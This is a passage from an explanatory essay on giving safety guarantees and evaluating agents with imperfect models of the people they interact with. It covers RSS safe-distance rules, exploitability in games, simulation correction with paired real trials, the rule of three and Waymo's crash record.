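A guarantee that holds for every counterpart in a permitted set C doesn't depend on how often each one appears, so it doesn't require a realistic model of them. In some cases C can include everyone. For example, if a shop's payment software rejects any refund larger than the price of the order, no customer can get one by persuading the agent, though the agent may still be useless at handling returns.

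Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied this reasoning to traffic in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. The simplest rule concerns the distance to the car in front. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, which is the one under test, and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at b_max at most. The smallest safe gap is

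d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before stopping, and the last is how far the front car travels.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 m at its original speed, another 0.25 m by accelerating, and 55.1 m while braking from 21 m/s. The front car covers 25 m while braking. The safe gap is therefore about 40 m, or two seconds of driving at that speed.

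To see why this is enough, suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. Because it brakes harder than the rear car, once it is slower it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. So the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps the final gap from falling below zero. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond in time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that each such episode ends without a collision, so the rear car never hits the front one, however long the drive lasts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks safety in the direction of travel with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems.

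Unlike the simulation lemma's guarantee, this one doesn't weaken with every step. It also holds if the driver in front brakes for no reason or is trying to cause a crash. The car can still be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others can't stop one of them from driving into it. RSS, which also has rules for cut-ins, right of way and poor visibility, aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

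### The price of caution

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, one assumption changes and the rest stay as in the example.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 40 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65 m |
| Tested car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 73 m |
| Tested car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 96 m |

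A developer allowing for every possible front car would leave 65 m, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses people and blocks traffic. For example, a car that changed lanes only where nobody else had to adjust their speed would be safe, but in dense traffic it might never change lanes. They want regulators to set the limits, so that everyone knows what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

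The assumptions about the tested car can fail too. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list worn brakes, wet brakes, cold tyres and slopes among the things that make a car stop more slowly than expected. Few people would want a car that always kept a gap large enough to be safe on an icy hill. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories and proving safety separately in each. The car could still fail to recognise which category it is in.

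They also found an omission in the original analysis, which assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Suppose the tested car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with everything else as before. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, because the tested car needs less distance to stop. But the tested car gets 0.75 m closer before it responds and another 1.1 m closer before it slows to the front car's speed. If it starts less than 1.9 m behind, the cars collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues' formula covers this case.

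### When drivers break the assumptions

Koopman and colleagues point out that most cars aren't designed to brake harder than about 10 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. Suppose the tested car follows at 40 m, assuming that the front car will brake no harder than 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10. In the worst case, the tested car needs 5 m more than it has and hits the front car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). If it could brake at 4.5 m/s² instead of the assumed minimum of 4, it would stop in time. In this example, a small breach of the assumed limit has limited consequences, and the tested car may have some margin.

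The assumption about the front car is also fairly safe because it concerns the car's brakes rather than its driver's intentions. Rules that depend on drivers being considerate are less reliable. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow RSS exactly at all times. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings and found that just over half of drivers strictly kept to a safe-distance rule, while most of the others broke it only slightly. Even if the tested car keeps a safe distance, a driver who breaks the rule can still hit it.

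Developers can turn a guarantee into a limit on the accident rate if they know how often its assumptions fail. If the front car brakes harder than the guarantee assumes in at most one drive in a million, and the tested car's brakes and sensors work as assumed, the tested car will hit the front car in at most one drive in a million. Developers then need to estimate only how often the front car brakes that hard, instead of the probability of every way a crash could unfold. But the estimate has to reflect how people drive in front of this particular car. If drivers learn that it always leaves a large gap, some may cut in and brake more often than they would in front of a human driver.

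### The worst possible opponent

In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a guarantee can cover every opponent. The minimax theorem states that such a game, if finite, has a value v* that the agent can secure on average whatever the opponent does:

v* = max_p min_c J(p, c) = min_c max_p J(p, c)

In matching pennies, with one coin at stake each round, v* is 0. An agent that shows heads at random half the time breaks even against anyone, including an opponent who knows its strategy.

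That safety has a price. Suppose the agent wins when the coins match, and its opponent shows heads 80% of the time. An agent that always shows heads would win 0.6 coins a round on average, while the safe one wins nothing. But if the opponent notices and switches to tails, the agent that always shows heads loses every round. The exploitability of an agent is the amount by which its result against its worst opponent falls short of the game's value:

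exploitability(p) = v* − min_c J(p, c)

It is 0 for the agent that randomises and 1 for the one that always shows heads.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a way to use an opponent model without having to trust it. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action and treats a departure from equilibrium play as real only when the evidence is strong. It then calculates a strategy that exploits these departures while hedging against the opponent playing well. Before using the strategy, it calculates exactly how much the worst possible opponent could win, and rejects the strategy if that exceeds a set budget. If the model is wrong, the agent may win less than it could have, but its expected loss stays within the budget.

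Hedging can greatly reduce exploitability while keeping part of the possible gain. Against one flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, a hedged strategy captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of the full counter-strategy. In three small games, all 36,000 audited hands stayed within the certified limits, up to a stated numerical tolerance. A simpler method, which mixed safe play with the full counter-strategy, exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6 in Leduc.

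Exploitability can be checked exactly only in games with known rules that are small enough to search completely. According to Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, the calculation is barely feasible for one simplified form of two-player poker, which has around 10^14 decision points. The no-limit form has around 10^160. When the rules must be learned from recordings, even finding a safe strategy requires data that satisfy a condition called unilateral concentration.

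For larger games, researchers train an exploiter, like the adversary that beat KataGo. If the exploiter holds the agent to a score of J(p, c₁), the agent's exploitability is at least v* − J(p, c₁), because the strongest possible opponent would do at least as well. The exploiter may have missed a better attack, so exploitability could be much higher. This method therefore can't provide a guarantee, which requires an upper bound on exploitability.

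Timbers and colleagues measured how much their exploiter can miss by testing it on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69% of the exploitability, while an older method designed for poker found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, their exploiter found 99% and the older method 65%. Their exploiter also learned to beat an early version of a chess program but none of the later ones. They suspect it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The chess program couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, so better opponents than the exploiter probably existed.

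Using several exploiters helps. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three in different ways and reports the most damaging result, but still describes it as a lower bound.

Ordinary matches can hide even more of an agent's weakness. Timbers and colleagues had a near-equilibrium program play Leduc poker against an agent trained by trial and error. The program won, but only 30% as much as the best possible opponent would have.

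### Partners who make mistakes

A minimax guarantee still holds when a human opponent makes mistakes, because they can only help the agent, but a cooperative partner's mistakes can hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games in which the agent moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the move that earns it 3 points if the person makes the best reply. The person makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both receive the same score, and the agent chooses the move that leads to 8 points if the person makes the best reply. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

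Planning for the worst partner doesn't solve the problem of a wrong counterpart model. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, a partner who never passes an onion holds every agent to zero, so all agents have the same worst-case score, however well they cook. When two robots meet in a corridor, one that chooses a side at random gets past half the time, even if the other is trying to block it, and no strategy guarantees more. But in a building where everyone keeps right, the same robot would needlessly get in people's way half the time.

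Assuming that the partner plays like the agent also works badly, as self-play showed in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues found that, when paired with human proxies, agents trained with a simple imitation model of people did better than self-play agents. They also did better with real people in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin. A rough model can therefore be useful without supporting any guarantee. It can also do harm, as when a planning program that relied fully on its model of the partner got stuck when the partner behaved differently.

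Developers can get a better guarantee in the corridor by assuming something about the partner, such as that each person always keeps to the same side. Under that assumption, an agent that starts on a random side and switches whenever it is blocked will be blocked at most once by each person, and 0.5 times on average. But people often step aside when someone is in their way, and if the person also switches after every block, the two can block each other indefinitely. An agent that instead chooses a side at random after each block, and keeps to the side that works, is blocked once on average by either kind of person. That is twice as often as the switching agent is blocked by people who never change sides.

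## How much real interaction is needed to correct a simulation?

A shop can let its agent handle 50 returns with real people, repeat the same 50 with simulated customers and compare the scores. The difference estimates the evaluation error, which the shop can subtract from the score of a much larger simulation. The shop doesn't have to prove that the simulated customers behave like people.

### Fifty paired conversations

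Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use it to test robots and call their version SureSim. They choose n cases at random and run each one both in reality and in simulation. They then run N further cases in simulation only. If Y_i and f_i are the real and simulated scores in paired case i, and f_j is the score in a further case, the estimate is

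estimate = (1/N) · Σ_j f_j + (1/n) · Σ_i (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the simulated average and the second is the correction. SureSim's main version also includes the paired runs in the simulated average, which makes little difference when N is large.

Suppose the agent succeeds with 30 of the 50 people and 37 of the 50 simulated customers, so the simulation overstates the agent's success rate by 14 percentage points. If the agent then succeeds in 76% of 1,000 further simulated conversations, the corrected estimate is 76 − 14 = 62%.

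The precision of this estimate depends on which conversations succeed as well as how many. If 29 tasks succeed with both the person and the simulated customer, the results differ in only nine cases. In one of them only the person gets the right refund, and in eight only the simulated customer does. The differences have a variance of 9/50 − 0.14² ≈ 0.16, and the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.16/50 + 0.76 · 0.24/1000) ≈ 0.11

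or 11 points. The 50 real conversations alone give 60% with a margin of 14 points. Adding the simulation is therefore worth about 21 more real conversations. Running it a million more times would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 differences.

If the real and simulated results share only 22 successes, both averages stay the same and the estimate is still 62%. But the results differ in 23 cases and the margin grows to about 19 points, so the shop would have done better to ignore the simulation. An overlap of about 22 is also what we would expect if the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones (0.60 × 0.74 × 50 ≈ 22).

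A simulator can thus be far too generous and still be useful if the excess is similar each time, but even one with exactly the right average can be useless for this purpose. Kantharuban and Mueller warn that giving a simulator a persona can even make its outcomes agree less with people's.

### Giving the simulation a weight

Control variates, an older statistical technique, avoid the damage from a poor simulator by giving its results a weight β:

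estimate = real average + β · (average of further simulated runs − average of paired simulated runs)

With β = 1, this is the earlier formula rearranged, and it again gives 60 + (76 − 74) = 62%. The term in parentheses is the simulation's contribution. The 50 paired tasks were slightly harder than usual with simulated customers, so the shop raises its real score by two points.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best weight from how closely the simulated results track the real ones. With 29 shared successes, the weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 61% and a margin just under 11 points. With 22, the weight is almost zero, so the estimate goes back to 60% and the margin to 14 points.

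The shop has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which adds some uncertainty. Badithela and colleagues warn that confidence intervals based on control variates can be too narrow in small samples. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials if the cases are a random sample of those the agent will face.

The possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results in the paired cases. With the best weight and unlimited simulated runs, the number of real trials needed falls in proportion to 1 − ρ². For an agent that succeeds about 60% of the time, a margin of five points requires roughly the following:

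| Correlation between real and simulated results | Real conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 369 |
| 0.3 | 336 |
| 0.6 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 70 |

A moderately good simulator therefore saves some real conversations, and only a very good one saves most of them.

### What the method has saved

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up objects such as toy kitchen items. In one experiment, they tried a control program trained only to put a tomato on a plate on sets of 60 other objects. They tested each object from five starting positions in reality and 100 slightly varied ones in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results was about 0.7. Simulating up to 700 further objects reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25%. For a second control program, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%.

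In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulation did not reduce the amount of real testing needed. The researchers had left out the hardest starting position, and the robot scored 0.98 out of 1 on average, so there was hardly any variation to predict. Developers can expect the same problem with any agent that almost always succeeds.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, report a much larger saving in real tests of self-driving cars. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions and added 781 simulated drives. The real and simulated measurements of the car's closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision. But the simulator rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives, and all the pairs came from the same driving policy, so the match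 was probably much closer than it would be if the simulator had to predict how people respond to a new policy.

They also used simulations with unreactive traffic, which take less compute, to reduce the number they needed with reactive traffic. In scenes near long vehicles, 350 paired runs were as precise as 715 reactive runs in measuring how far the car's path differed from the recorded one. For close calls at intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of simulation was only about 0.43. This is plausible, since how close two cars come depends heavily on whether the other driver reacts.

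Some engineers combine control variates with importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common and then reweights the results. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) uses several stand-in models of the tested car at once, because any single model may behave too differently from the real car. Luo and colleagues caution that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, severe failures. They also assume that the real drives are typical, though companies often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations.

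### When the counterpart is a person

SureSim's robots handle objects, which have no memory of earlier trials. Even so, Badithela and colleagues note that two real trials from the same starting position can end differently because of small changes in lighting or placement. People vary much more, and they remember what they have done. A customer who has just returned an air purifier would approach a second return differently. A real interaction and its simulated counterpart can share a task, but the real one shows only what one person did on one occasion.

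Even a perfect simulator has limited benefit, because conversations about the same task often end differently with different people. Suppose the agent succeeds with 80% of people on half of the tasks and 40% on the other half, and the simulated customers behave exactly like people. If the shop runs each paired task once in simulation and gives the simulator full weight, the margin of error from 50 pairs is about 18 points, compared with 14 without simulation. If it averages many simulated runs of each task, the margin falls to about 12 points, which is the lowest possible with a simulator given only the task.

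A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the simulated customers are unrealistic. Evaluators can measure how much ordinary human variation contributes to it by having several people attempt each task, as Zhou and colleagues did. They should also simulate each paired task many times, which is inexpensive. A simulator would need information about the person, such as how patient they are, to predict results more closely.

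The correction is also specific to one agent, because the simulator's error can change when the agent does. Luo and colleagues leave agents whose policies change to future work. Developers don't need a faithful counterpart model in advance, but they must collect some real interactions for each substantially different agent.

### Can past human data replace new trials?

Companies would save more if they could correct a simulation with data from before the new version existed. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tried this at Amazon. They used 67 past tests that compared how often customers clicked on two versions of marketing material, such as a banner. For each test, a language model played 1,000 customers based on its original participants, and each simulated customer saw both versions.

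The predicted effects were several times too large. To correct them, the researchers simulated customers' behaviour from before each test, when everyone saw the old version, and compared it with what they had done. They used the difference to adjust the predictions for the new version. In 16 of the comparisons, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77.

That is less impressive than it sounds because most of the real effects were small, so shrinking the predictions towards zero would also have removed much of the error. The simulation picked the better version about 70% of the time, but always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. Repeating the real test would have given the same answer only about 69% of the time, because the original results were noisy. Hut and Masoero conclude that there is no clear evidence that the simulation could identify the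 better version.

*UserArena* (2026) compares simulators with the result of one real test of two ways to rank products in an online shop. The best simulator predicted 71% of the true change in clicks, and the other specialised ones predicted between 2% and 30%. Two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated the change. Dividing the best simulator's prediction by 0.71 would give the right answer for this test, but one comparison can't show whether the same factor would work for the next. Persson and colleagues' conditions for reusing human data, described earlier, concern this problem.

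A less ambitious approach is to use the simulation to suggest what to test with people. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, describe 12 studies for companies and present the results as hypotheses. In one, an in-car assistant helped simulated users cancel a stop on their route. It met their preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often when they volunteered those preferences than when they waited to be asked. The difference appeared with all three language models that played the users, so the developers have good reason to check with real drivers whether the assistant asks enough questions.

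### No failures so far

Corrected averages don't help much with failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose the agent handles 300 real returns and never refunds the wrong order. The usual formula gives a failure rate of zero with a margin of zero, which is obviously too confident. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This equals 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 300 returns, the limit is 1%. To bring it down to one in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 real returns without a failure. Simulated returns don't count towards this number, because the simulated customers may never do whatever makes the agent fail.

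Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Smith (2018) quotes the 275-million-mile figure in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list on system safety.

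Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer cars about 96. Chance alone can easily move such a count by ten in either direction, so with many fewer miles the difference would be indistinguishable from random variation.

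### What Waymo's record shows

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, almost the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. The company says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if there had been no deaths, and would show only that the cars were no worse than the national average.

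Waymo therefore counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. The uncertainty is large with only three crashes, but even a true average of nine would be a reduction of about 85%. Establishing a difference this large takes far fewer miles than establishing a 20% difference.

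The record is less conclusive for individual cities. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of them, so the rule of three gives an upper limit for each:

| City | Miles driven | Human crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

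By this measure, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's record of none could easily be luck.

Waymo made these calculations itself, using crash reports that it must file with the American road-safety agency NHTSA and that anyone can check. The serious-injury count also depends on police reports, and Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" when it can't get the police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

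The comparison covers city streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a separate result. It also combines many versions of the software. People have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that a new version does no worse. At the 4 million miles a week that it reported earlier, the whole fleet would need three or four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, and the software would probably have changed again by then.

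Waymo can't wait that long before each release, so it decides whether a version is ready using a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results. It treats the crash record as a later check on that process. Some of the evidence on deaths comes from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they can't show whether the cars would cause kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers don't.

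### Releasing in stages

If only real use can show whether an agent performs well, developers can limit the harm from unexpected failures by releasing it in stages. They first let the agent handle a small share of customers or drive in a small area, then expand its use if it does well.

The developers can use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand. After n conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. They should therefore be prepared for up to about six failures if the next stage has 2n conversations, and up to about 30 if it has 10n. A shop that could tolerate six wrong refunds but not 30 should double the agent's workload at each stage instead of multiplying it by ten. If a failure could kill someone, even one may be too many, so the developers need strong evidence from other tests before the first stage.

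An early stage also provides real interactions to pair with simulated ones. The shop can rerun a random sample of the agent's tasks in simulation and use the new pairs to update the correction. If it also assigns customers at random to the old and new agents, it can compare the two agents without relying on the simulator.

Each stage has to include the conditions the agent will face in the next. Waymo had a low crash rate on city streets, but repeated incidents in construction zones led it to pause freeway rides. Similarly, an agent's record on 10,000 returns by regular customers is little evidence of how it will handle people trying to cheat it.

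Success in an early stage can also change how customers behave. Once customers learn that a certain story gets them a refund, they can share it, and a failure that never occurred in the first 3,000 conversations may occur every day. The rule of three gave the right limit for the original customers, but that limit may not hold after their behaviour changes. The Lucas critique applies to the correction for the same reason, and the 14-point error measured in the first month may be out of date by the sixth.

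Developers can watch for such changes by continuing to pair a small random sample of real interactions with simulated ones, but the sample has to be large enough to reveal a change in time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%, a shop needs nearly 400 real conversations from before the change and as many from after it. At 50 returns a week, collecting the second group would take about eight weeks.

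### What regulators accept

Vehicle regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence but expect manufacturers to compare it with physical tests. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer has to show that the simulation is valid for those situations and that its results match those of physical tests. Simulation can't replace the track tests the regulation prescribes.

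The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has also published guidelines for testing automated driving, which include a credibility assessment for virtual tests. Manufacturers should show what their simulation can do, how accurate it is, that its software works correctly, that their staff are trained to use it and that it suits its purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires such an assessment for the approval of fully automated vehicles.

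These comparisons work best for brakes, sensors and road surfaces, where engineers can repeat a physical test and expect nearly the same result. They are weaker evidence about other road users. On a test track, the pedestrian is usually a dummy and the other drivers are professionals following instructions. A simulation can match such a test to within a few centimetres and still be wrong about whether an ordinary driver would have let the car merge. In the United States, crash reports required by NHTSA provide evidence from ordinary traffic, but only after the cars are on the road.
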